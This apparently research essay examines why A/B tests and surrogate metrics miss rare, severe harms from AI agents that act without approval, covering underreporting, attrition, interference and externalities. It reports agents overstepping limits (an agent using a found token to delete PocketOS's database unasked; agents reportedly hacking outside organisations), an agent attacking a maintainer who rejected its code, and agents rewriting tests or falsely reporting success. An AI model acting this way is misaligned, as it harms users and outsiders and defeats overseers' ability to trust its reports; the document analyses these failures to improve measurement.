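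The usual remedy is to add more early signals. Athey and colleagues use the example of clickbait, where clicks predict purchases badly but clicks and time spent on the site together do better. For an agent, the company could add the number of deletions the agent makes without approval, which is much closer to the harm. However, the model needs past data to weight that number. If past assistants always asked first, the number was close to zero for everyone, and the analyst would have to guess how much harm each unapproved deletion does. The method requires the past data to cover every combination of early signals that occurs in the experiment. An analyst can check this, and the arm in which the agent acts without asking would fail.

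Athey and colleagues also calculate how wrong an index can be when Prentice's condition fails. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, any true effect is consistent with the data. If the analyst can show that effects bypassing the index change the outcome by at most c, and the past data are otherwise comparable, then the true effect is within c of the estimate. An estimated gain of $1 would justify a launch only if the company had other evidence that acting unasked adds less than $1 per user in losses not reflected in the early signals.

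### Metrics that learn to be sensitive

Some companies use machine learning to construct surrogate metrics from past experiments. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) used 153 past comparisons from ShareChat and its sister app Moj to learn a weighted sum of short-term metrics, chosen to detect differences between versions as reliably as possible. The learned metric had up to 78% more statistical power than the company's main long-term metric, and using both together raised power by up to 210%. The company could match the main metric's power with as little as 12% of the users that metric required.

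Jeunen and Ustimenko tried to avoid metrics that strongly favour the wrong version. An earlier method chose each metric's weights to maximise the average number of standard errors between past results and zero. A few enormous successes could then outweigh a test in which the metric favoured the wrong version. Jeunen and Ustimenko minimised p-values instead, which adds little reward for making an already convincing result more convincing and penalises errors of direction more heavily. They also recommend using learned metrics alongside existing ones.

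But this approach gives rare losses very little weight, so although it is a sensible way to detect that two versions differ, it is a terrible way to decide which one is better. For a single test with uncorrelated metrics, each metric's best weight is proportional to the size of its effect divided by its variance. In the confirmation example, the effect on severe losses is twice as large as the effect on ordinary value, but the variance is 1,500 times as large. A dollar of ordinary value would therefore count 750 times as much as a dollar lost to a severe failure.

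The learned metric also depends on how the company labels its past tests. ShareChat based its labels mostly on significant changes in the main metric or in guardrails, with further checks such as repeated tests and long-term holdouts. If those measures missed a harm, the learned metric isn't trained to reflect it.

### What 200 Netflix tests can show

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for surrogates. The study used 14 days of Netflix data to predict the average effect over 63 days in each of 1,098 treatment arms. Decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months 95% of the time. Among the arms that would have been launched based on the surrogate, 79% were also significant improvements at two months. No arm with a favourable surrogate result was significantly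 harmful in the longer measurement.

Decisions based on two-week results missed 35% of the arms that Netflix would have launched at two months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for this by running about 53% more experiments, which is realistic when each one takes two weeks instead of two months. This is a good argument for short tests of ordinary product changes, since longer tests would lead to fewer mistakes per test but also fewer improvements per year.

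The 95% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results weren't significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with them that often. By the paper's figures, about 86.5% of the surrogate results weren't significant either. The two approaches must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of arms, which suggests that the true agreement rate was slightly below 95%.

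A record of no harmful launches in 1,098 arms also does not rule out rare ones. Even if every arm were an independent draw from the same population, a harmful-launch rate of 1 in 370 would be consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. At a rate of 1 in 370, even 10,000 arms would include about 27 harmful launches.

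The bigger limitation is that the study tested only algorithms that personalise what people see on Netflix, whose failures are minor compared with an agent deleting a company's database. The surrogate and the outcome were also the same metric, averaged over 14 days and 63 days respectively. If Netflix had instead tested an agent that caused one additional severe failure per 100,000 users, neither average would have moved noticeably, so the two would have agreed while both missed the harm. The study therefore supports using early engagement to predict later engagement, but it couldn't have detected the rare, severe failures an agent can cause.

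Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe recognised some of these limits. They thought a metric's early value could be a poor guide to its later value when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event, or when the company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. A severe failure after a company removes the approval step fits both descriptions. The participants also generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiment. For example, engagement after 7 days may predict engagement after 60 days in past tests of notifications, but a team could break that link by sending everyone a notification every seventh day.

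Netflix seems to follow this advice. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), it chose a new surrogate using 123 past tests that resembled the future tests it wanted to judge, such as tests of changes to recommendations. To do the same for unapproved actions, an AI company would need past tests in which an agent acted without approval and the company tracked the losses for months.

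### How far a surrogate can be trusted when conditions change

Several methods deal with unmeasured common causes. Bibaut and colleagues learn the link between surrogate and outcome from past experiments, using only the differences that random assignment created. People with more free time are equally common in every arm, so they no longer distort the estimate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses the same problem for companies whose past data don't come from experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, in which methods based on non-experimental data sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

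*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) examines how different the new situation would have to be for the surrogate to mislead. The method starts with a study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. It generates many alternative versions of the relationship between them, each a limited distance from the original, and calculates the effect that each version implies for the new treatment. Relying on the surrogate is fairly safe if the treatment becomes harmful only under relationships very unlike the original, but not if small changes are enough to make it harmful.

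An analyst with only one earlier study has to choose how much the relationship might vary. Hsiao and Parast instead estimate this from several completed studies and report the probability that the new treatment is harmful. This is better than assuming that nothing has changed, but the probability can be misleadingly low when the new treatment differs from all the earlier ones. Suppose that across a company's past launches, the surrogate's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cents per user. A predicted gain of $1 would be five standard deviations above zero, so the probability of harm would be about 1 in 3.5 million. If all those launches involved assistants that asked before acting, this figure would be almost useless for judging one that acts without asking.

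*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious way to use a surrogate. A trial never shows how the same person would have fared in both arms, so the method considers a range of possibilities consistent with the data and uses the surrogate in the way that performs best in the worst case. When the data are compatible with the surrogate improving while the outcome gets worse, the method gives the surrogate less weight, or none. It can also adjust for a new population with a different mix of people. But it needs a randomised trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome in each arm. An AI company would first have to run a test comparing an AI that asks before acting with one that acts on its own, with enough users and for long enough to detect the delayed losses.

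*PROXIMA* (2026) describes a way to score how reliable an existing surrogate is and find the groups of users for whom it fails. With a year of data on both versions, this check might find the wavering users in the retention table. It would work less well for severe failures, because the victims may have nothing in common beforehand.

A company can still calculate how large a missed loss would reverse its decision. In the confirmation example, the gain predicted from the surrogate is $1 per user and each severe failure costs $200,000, so one additional failure per 200,000 users would cancel the gain. Engineers and security experts could use evidence about what the agent does when it goes wrong to try to judge whether acting without confirmation might cause failures at that rate.

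## Harms that are not logged, arrive late or are blamed on something else

A company can count severe failures, or check a surrogate against them, only if it has a record of them. Suppose that on the tenth day of a test, an assistant in the act arm deletes a folder of client contracts while tidying a shared drive. For that loss to affect the results, somebody has to notice the folder is missing, and the company has to hear about it before the test ends. An analyst then has to connect the report to a user in the act arm, and some metric has to count it as harm.

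### From the event to the dashboard

The table applies these steps to the severe failures in the confirmation example. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance that a failure passes that step, given that it passed the steps above.

| Step | Chance of passing | Share of all failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the loss | 80% | 80% |
| The company gets a record of it | 50% | 40% |
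| The record arrives before the test ends | 60% | 24% |
| An analyst can link it to the user's arm | 70% | 17% |
| A metric counts it as harm | 60% | 10% |

None of these chances is especially low, but only about 10% of the failures reach the dashboard. If that share is the same in both arms, the recorded rate is 0.1 per 100,000 users in the ask arm and 0.2 in the act arm. Detecting the rise then takes about ten times as many users, more than 23 million per arm instead of 2.4 million.

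Even a test that large would underestimate the harm. The act arm's extra loss of $2 per user would appear as 20 cents, and the company would calculate a net gain of 80 cents instead of a loss of $1. It would have to record more than half of all failures for the result to have the right sign. If the company knew what share of failures it recorded, it could correct the estimate by dividing the measured loss by that share, but it's hard to know how many failures go unreported.

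The share of failures that gets recorded may also differ between the arms. An assistant that asks for approval shows the user each step and can store the answer, which makes a missing folder easier to trace. If the company recorded 20% of failures in the ask arm and 10% in the act arm, both arms could show 0.2 per 100,000 even though the act arm failed twice as often, and adding users would not reveal the difference. But someone who approved a deletion may feel responsible and never complain, which would make the ask arm look safer than it is.

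Ten percent is probably too low for severe failures such as deletions, because people complain more about a lost database than about a misspelt email. The same may not hold for leaks. When an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the owner still has the file and may never learn that somebody else has a copy.

### Missing, late and misattributed records

Sometimes a company records a loss but counts it as something else. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on the hosting company Railway's public support forum, a customer (antjanlaban, 2026) described deleting the wrong storage volume and losing a production database. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Weeks later, a bot marked the thread "solved" because nobody had written in it recently. A guardrail metric based on unsolved tickets would have improved at that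 point.

In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error and then finding that it had deleted the disk with the data. Nobody replied, and the customer marked the thread solved, which could mean that they recovered the data or gave up.

Delay is a separate problem, because even a perfect record is useless to a test that has already ended. Suppose failures occur evenly over a test of T days and take m days on average to come to light, with the delays following an exponential distribution. The share that surfaces before the test ends is then

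1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

In a two-week test with an average reporting delay of 30 days, about 20% of the failures that happen during the test are reported before it ends. The company can raise that share to about 89% by matching new reports to the original assignments for another 60 days, without keeping anyone on the act version for longer. It would need to know when the agent acted as well as when the user complained. Otherwise, if it launches the act version to everybody after the test, it could blame the ask version for a later failure because the user had been assigned to the ask version during the test.

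When an agent deletes a folder, the user may assume that a colleague did it, or an engineer may blame the storage system and pass the case to another team. People can also blame an agent for something it didn't do. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) wrote that Railway's agent had announced erasing a volume and all its data. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the data should still be there. Nobody in the thread confirmed this, and another automatic message later marked the thread as solved.

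False reports add noise even when they are equally common in both arms. If each arm in the example also had one false report per 100,000 users, detecting the rise would take about 180 million users per arm. Investigating each report would remove much of that noise, but better logging or a longer wait would not.

### When the people who were harmed leave

A user whose work an agent has destroyed may stop using the product and send no more data. A metric averaged over the remaining users then leaves out the worst outcomes. This is attrition bias, which arises when the people who leave one arm differ from those who leave the other in ways that affect the outcome.

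Suppose a company measures the value people get in the second week of a test. In the ask arm, everyone gets $10. In the act arm, 98% of people get $10.50 and 2% lose $100. The true average in the act arm is $8.29, but if everyone who lost money leaves, the average among those who remain is $10.50. The company measures a gain of 50 cents when the true effect is a loss of $1.71.

Many metrics avoid this by dividing by everyone assigned to the arm and counting absent users as zero. That is better, but it still gives the act arm an average of $10.29, because a user who lost $100 and left counts the same as one who went on holiday.

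The comparison stays fair if similar people leave both arms in equal numbers. Approval prompts can also drive people away. If the least patient users leave the arm that asks for approval, those who remain may look unusually content, which biases the comparison in favour of asking.

An analyst can look for the problem by comparing how many people leave each arm. In the example above, with 10,000 users per arm, about 200 additional departures would stand out even if 5% of users left for ordinary reasons. This comparison is impractical for severe failures. If 5% of users again left for ordinary reasons, and a severe failure drove away one more in every 100,000 in the act arm, detecting the difference would take about 7.5 billion users per arm. The company would do better to contact people who left soon after the agent took an irreversible step without approval.

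### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Wang and colleagues include this nine-second deletion in their collection of incidents.

The founder of PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, agree on the main events. An AI agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file on a PocketOS computer. It used the token to tell Railway to delete the volume holding the live database, although nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway's system carried out the command at once. The founder, Crane, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* as Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had been trying to fix a credentials problem in a staging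 environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

Before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data, Crane wrote in the post that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable and that the company recovered all the data. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the more recent data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

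Crane also writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create one with too much access. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while some social media users blamed PocketOS for letting the agent have so much access. Each explanation could be partly right, and a company that must record a single cause may well choose a mistake made by another party.

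Press reports added errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, but Cursor's maker was a separate company, Anysphere, according to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, as does the AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time since the deletion. The OECD entry also lists "significant data loss", which was a fair description until Railway recovered the data.

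If the agent had been part of an A/B test, most ordinary product metrics would hardly have changed. The table shows the likely effect on several of them. The Cursor metrics are the ones Jackson and colleagues used to judge the company's Composer model.

| Company | Metric | Likely effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Edits that persist in the user's code | None, because the deletion wasn't an edit |
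| Cursor | Dissatisfied follow-up messages | One more, when Crane asked for an explanation |
| Railway | Valid requests carried out | One more success |
| PocketOS | Subscription payments | Little at first |
| PocketOS | Customers able to find their bookings | A sharp fall |

Payments would have changed slowly because the payment processor, Stripe, kept billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Only the last metric would have shown a disaster, and neither Cursor nor Railway would normally have it. Much of the harm also fell on rental firms that weren't Cursor's users. Crane describes their customers arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars the firms had no records for.

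Railway found out because Crane publicly alerted its chief executive within ten minutes. Within days, the company had changed its system to keep deleted data for 48 hours and let customers undo deletions. This supports the view that companies learn of severe failures without a metric for them. But antjanlaban had reported losing a production database through the same command 11 days before PocketOS did, and Railway still carried out such deletions immediately. Because a person made that earlier mistake, it was a warning about the command rather than about AI agents in particular.

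### The lost season of a Swedish television show

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

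TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had "acted independently" and attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) points out that this didn't rule out AI involvement. Giving an agent too much access is also a human error. But according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation later found that no AI was involved.

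TV4 has confirmed that the edit is gone, that the raw footage survives, and that the programme will start in 2027 instead of November 2026. Unnamed sources dispute the cause that TV4 found in its own investigation. TV4's finding is the better evidence, so this shouldn't count as an AI failure unless new evidence emerges.

Headlines can stay unchanged after such corrections. The body of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 found human error, but anyone counting AI failures from headlines would still include the case.

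If an agent had deleted the edit, the agent's maker would probably have learned little from its usual metrics. Deleting files can be a normal part of managing a server, and recutting the season could even have increased use of the software. The public reports don't name an AI product, so no company could have matched the loss to a user in one of its tests.

### An agent's own report of success

Many companies want to measure how often an agent completes its tasks, and the easiest way is to let the agent report it. These reports are a poor measure of harm because the agent may be mistaken or may have cheated.

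A coding agent can cheat, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes it. An agent that cheats on a task will often present it as done, although cheating isn't the same as falsely reporting success.

A new version of an agent may overstate its success more than the old one did, which biases a comparison that could be fair if both overstated it equally. Suppose the old version completes 80% of its tasks and reports failure on the rest. The new version completes 78%, falsely reports success on 12% and reports failure on 10%. The new version therefore reports success on 90% of its tasks and the old one on 80%. An A/B test with one task per user would need only about 200 users per arm to detect this apparent improvement.

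An agent can also give a false report without any intent to deceive. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but if this one was right, the agent could have mistakenly listed the deletion as a successful fix. The agent in danniel-porto's case may have made the opposite mistake by reporting a deletion that never took effect. In both cases, Railway's records of what happened to the volume are better evidence than the agent's description.

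### What the logs need to contain

Often no single company has the whole record of a failure. In the PocketOS case, Cursor could know which version of its agent the customer was using, Anthropic handled the requests to the model, Railway recorded the deletion, and PocketOS knew what the data were worth. Cursor would have needed all of this to estimate the loss and assign it to an arm of an A/B test.

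In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link the separate requests it receives from other companies' Claude-based agents into sessions. If Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic can't tell whether the trade goes through. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but even a complete record doesn't necessarily show what a deleted file was worth.

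A useful record of a severe failure would contain:

1. the version of the agent and the user's arm;
2. each step with outside effects, when the agent took it, and whether a person approved it;
3. whether anyone could undo the step, and for how long;
4. when the harm occurred and when somebody noticed it;
5. any later complaints, refunds or repairs, linked to the step that caused them;
6. an estimate of the loss, which the company revises as it learns more.

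Even if a company knows every run in which harm occurred, the timing of the harm matters. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENT-RISK* that a company may be unable to determine the risk under a stricter safety check, however many runs it collects, if its logs omit whether the harm came before or after the point at which that check would have stopped the agent.

An agent could attach the same identifier to every command it sends during a task, so that different companies could link their records. With such an identifier, Railway could have told Cursor which run deleted the volume without seeing the user's conversation.

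A detailed log of everything an agent does with someone's email and files is a privacy risk. Anthropic's study used a privacy-preserving tool that leaves out groups of similar actions if too few customers perform them. That rule suits a study of typical use, but it would remove a severe failure that happened to only one customer. To limit the privacy risk, a company could keep detailed records only of irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates are about 0.8% of agents' actions through its API.

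Making a step reversible can also improve the records of harm. Since Railway began keeping deleted data for 48 hours, a customer who restores a volume leaves a dated record of a deletion that somebody regretted. Railway could count these restorations without waiting for a complaint, but the count would miss people who noticed the loss after 48 hours.

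## Harm to people outside the experiment

An agent's actions can affect people and businesses other than its users, such as the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS's database. A company can therefore miss much of the harm even if it records everything that happens to its users.

An experiment can miss harm to other people in two ways. In interference, one person's assignment changes another person's outcome, so the difference between the arms no longer measures the effect of a launch. In an unmeasured externality, the harmed person is in neither arm, and none of the company's metrics covers them.

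### When one arm affects the other

The difference in means estimates the average treatment effect only if no user's outcome depends on another user's version. Agents that share a resource can easily break this assumption.

Suppose agents that act without asking send more requests to a server that all users share. The resulting slowdown costs every user in both arms of the experiment $2 × f per fortnight, where f is the share of users who have these agents. If half of all users have them, every user loses $1 per fortnight, so the measured difference between the arms is zero. Launching the agents to everyone would cost each user $2 per fortnight.

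If acting also brings the $1 gain in ordinary value from the confirmation example, and severe failures are left aside, a user in the ask group has a value of −2f and a user in the act group has a value of 1 − 2f. The test therefore shows a gain of $1 whatever f is. But a launch raises f from 0 to 1, so each user's value actually falls by $1, from $0 to −$1.

Response time is a common guardrail, but it wouldn't help here because users in both arms wait for the same server. The company might notice that the whole service had become slower, but not if the test was small. If 10,000 of ten million users were in the act arm, the slowdown would cost each user a fifth of a cent.

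Delays can also grow faster than the number of act users. In a standard queueing model, the average response time is 1/(capacity − load). If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 with no users on the act version, 85 with half and 90 with all, its average response times are 50, 67 and 100 milliseconds. A test on half the users therefore adds 17 milliseconds, while a launch to all of them adds 50.

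Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. An agent that books a restaurant table immediately will often beat one that asks its user first. The act arm gains tables that the ask arm loses, so the difference between the arms counts each of those tables twice. After a launch, everyone's agent is equally fast and there are no more tables than before. On the other hand, if an agent fixes a shared document for colleagues in both arms, the test will understate its value.

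### When the harmed person is in neither arm

An externality is a cost or benefit to someone who has no part in the decision that causes it. Suppose the act version sends 20 more emails per user to strangers over the two weeks. Together, those emails bring the user $1 in new business, but each one wastes 10 cents' worth of its recipient's time. Strangers therefore lose $2 for every $1 that users gain, and the experiment misses this loss because it collects data only on users.

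The table compares the examples, in dollars per user.

| Example | Ask arm | Act arm | Measured difference | True effect of a full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower shared server, no other effect | −$1 | −$1 | $0 | −$2 |
| Slower shared server and a $1 gain | −$1 | $0 | +$1 | −$1 |
| Competition for restaurant tables | −$1 | +$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| Emails to strangers | $0 | +$1 | +$1 | −$1, counting the strangers |

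The email test correctly estimates that acting unasked is worth $1 to users, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. The harm is also common, since 10,000 users in the act group would send 200,000 unwanted emails.

If a recipient also uses the assistant, the company has data on them, and the externality becomes a case of interference. A big email provider may therefore be able to measure harm that a small start-up can't.

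If outsiders bore all the losses from the severe failures in the confirmation example, a test that measured only users' losses would miss the rise in failures, even with 2.4 million users per arm. To detect it, the company would also have to count what its agents did.

### Randomising groups or time periods

When the arms of an experiment share servers, the easiest solution is to give each arm its own servers, in proportion to its size. When people affect one another in more complicated ways, the company can randomise whole groups.

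It could, for example, give everyone in an organisation the same version. But colleagues resemble one another, so each additional colleague adds less information than a stranger would. If each group has m members, and ρ is the correlation between two members' outcomes, the number of users the test needs rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 people per organisation and a ρ of 0.05, the required sample size rises by a factor of 3.45. Detecting the $1 gain then takes about 21,700 users per arm instead of 6,300, drawn from about 435 organisations.

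If severe failures affect people independently, the correlation within groups (ρ) is close to zero and grouping adds few users to the required sample, though the test still needs 2.4 million users per arm. But one deleted database can harm a whole organisation. Each organisation then counts as a single observation, and if 1 in 100,000 organisations suffers such a failure in the ask arm and 2 in 100,000 in the act arm, the test needs 2.4 million organisations per arm.

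Randomising by region also deals with competition between organisations, such as the race for restaurant tables, but there are few regions to randomise. No matter how many people live in them, k regions per arm provide no more information than k/ρ independent users, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a region. With a ρ of 0.01, ten regions per arm are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent users, enough to detect a gain of $2.50 but not one of $1.

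A company that knows who messages whom can instead divide its users into social clusters with few links between them and randomise whole clusters. Suppose unapproved messages cost a user $2 if all of that user's contacts have the act version, and proportionally less if fewer do. When the company randomises individuals, about half of everyone's contacts have the act version, so the cost is about the same in both groups and the test shows only the $1 gain. When it randomises clusters, and 80% of each person's contacts are in the same cluster, about 90% of an act user's contacts have the act version, compared with 10% of an ask user's. The test then shows a loss of 60 cents, much closer to the true loss of $1. Larger clusters would reduce the remaining error, but there would be fewer of them, so the test would have less power.

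The company can also switch all users between the two versions at random times, which is called a switchback design. The number of periods then limits the statistical power. If average value per user, expressed as a fortnightly rate, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $1, detecting a $1 change takes about 16 days on each version, even with a hundred million users.

When an experiment switches between versions over time, shorter periods provide more observations, but a backlog from one period can slow the next. If the experiment turns approval prompts off for a day, people who still expect them may stop checking the agent's work. A failure discovered weeks later is also hard to attribute to a version.

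None of these designs would reveal how much the emails harm strangers. Whether a company randomised by organisation, region or week, it would still measure only the $1 gain to its users. Someone has to collect data from the recipients. Randomising by week could then help, because the company could survey a sample of recipients and compare the answers from act weeks and ask weeks.

### An attack on a volunteer programmer

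Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him online and published a post that attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

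The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent mentioned comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The attack was therefore probably autonomous, though the evidence comes partly from an operator nobody can identify.

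The agent wasn't part of a company's A/B test. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. In an A/B test, its operator would have looked like a satisfied user, because the agent worked for 59 hours in one stretch, needed only replies of a few words, and was still running six days after the post. The closed code change would have counted as one failed task.

Shambaugh would not have appeared in the data. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. Shambaugh's prompt public reply seems to have limited the damage, but someone with less time or technical knowledge might not have managed one.

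Even the code change did some harm to outsiders. Shambaugh had set the task aside for new programmers to learn from, and had spent longer describing it than writing the code would have taken.

### The load on open-source projects

Most harm to outsiders is probably less dramatic than a personal attack. Maintainers of free software, for instance, now spend much of their time on security reports that people and agents produce with AI. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *The pressure* that by May 2026 reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and took up almost all of his working days.

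Stenberg wrote in a weekly letter that about ten vulnerability reports a day arrived for several days in October. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days of work. Even at two hours each, one day's ten reports would take 20 hours. In an informal poll Stenberg ran in April, more than twenty other projects described a similar trend.

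Not all of this work is harm. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that current reports are typically accurate. Fixing the bugs makes curl better for everyone who uses it. People also submit many of the reports themselves, so autonomous actions account for only part of the load.

The curl project had asked to join Anthropic's scanning service, and in November it received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Finding 41 real problems is impressive for such a heavily checked program. But a metric that counted reported vulnerabilities would have overstated the number confirmed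 ninefold and left out the maintainers' time.

Some of the harm may fall on curl's users. Since October 26, the project has handled all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

The public process also creates the outcome data that most tests lack. Anyone can look up how curl's maintainers rated each finding. An AI company could compare those ratings between the arms of a test if it recorded which arm each finding came from.

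The outsiders affected can also be whole organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, according to ABC News (*Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Muncaster (*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found a further case.

### Returning the cost to the company

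The best reply to the problem of externalities is that outsiders can complain, report incidents or sue. A company that expects this has a reason to care about people who aren't in its data.

Complaints are a good way to detect frequent harms. If one in a thousand recipients of the 200,000 unwanted emails complained, the company would receive 200 complaints about the act arm and would almost certainly notice the problem. One complaint about a severe failure can be enough to start an investigation, but it can't show that the act arm fails more often.

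But the victim has to know whom to complain to. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Some outsiders also don't want to complain. For example, a lawyer may be glad to receive a confidential file from an opponent's agent.

Outsiders can try to limit the harm themselves. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. A project that has agreed to receive reports has more influence. Stenberg writes, for example, that curl may reconsider its place in Anthropic's programme if the findings stay this trivial.

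The main advantage of incident reporting for rare harm is that companies can learn from one another's failures, including kinds that would probably never occur in their own tests. However, incident databases don't provide failure rates, so a company can't use them to calculate how much an approval prompt reduces the risk.

Liability can make a company pay for the harm directly. Suppose that in the confirmation example, the company earns the full $1 per user from acting without asking, while outsiders bear all the severe losses, an additional $2 of harm per user. If victims trace the loss to the company and recover it in full with probability q, the company's expected cost is $2 × q per user, so it loses money on the act version only if q is above 50%. A court that knew q could correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/q.

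In Rathbun's case, q was close to zero while the operator remained unknown. Shambaugh therefore calls for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and hold operators liable. Such rules would help most with large losses, since few maintainers would sue over two wasted hours. They would work less well against a company too small to pay. A start-up with $5 million can't lose more than that, even if its agent does $20 million of damage.

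Lawsuits also arrive long after a two-week test ends, and they are as rare as the failures that cause them. Liability gives a company a reason to estimate severe losses, but doesn't make them easier to detect in an A/B test. Insurance could help by turning a rare loss into a regular cost. If an insurer charged $2 more per user to cover the act version, the company could subtract that from the $1 gain before deciding whether to launch. The insurer would still need another way to estimate how often the agent fails.

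## Why "no significant increase in harm" does not show safety

Suppose the company in the confirmation example counts every severe failure, traces each one to the right arm and includes outsiders' losses. After a two-week test, its analyst reports "no significant increase in severe failures". Under the usual rule, the company can launch the act version, because no guardrail has become significantly worse.

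A finding of "no significant increase in harm" means only that the data are compatible with no increase. They may also be compatible with an increase that would make the launch a mistake. To show that the version that acts autonomously is safe enough, the company has to rule out every increase large enough to matter, which usually takes far more data.

Medical researchers have made this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet their 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably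 compatible with the data, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The usual launch rule rewards this mistake, because a smaller test is less likely to find significant harm. A test just large enough to detect the $1 gain from acting unasked would almost never find a significant increase in severe failures.

### What an uneventful test can rule out

In a test with 50,000 users per arm, the act arm has no severe failures 37% of the time, although its true rate is 2 per 100,000. The company can still calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. If each user has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance that none of n users has one is

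(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, at least one failure would occur more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate after a test with no failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never had a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

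For 50,000 users, the upper limit is 6 per 100,000. Even if the company knew that the ask arm's rate was 1 per 100,000, the act version could plausibly cause 5 additional failures per 100,000 users, which would cost an average of $10 per user. An increase of only 0.5 per 100,000 would cancel the $1 gain.

The company would need 200,000 users in the act arm with no failures to bring the upper limit down to 1.5 per 100,000, the rate at which the gain and the extra loss would be equal. Even if the act version were exactly as safe as the ask version, this would happen only about 14% of the time.

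### The RotaShield vaccine

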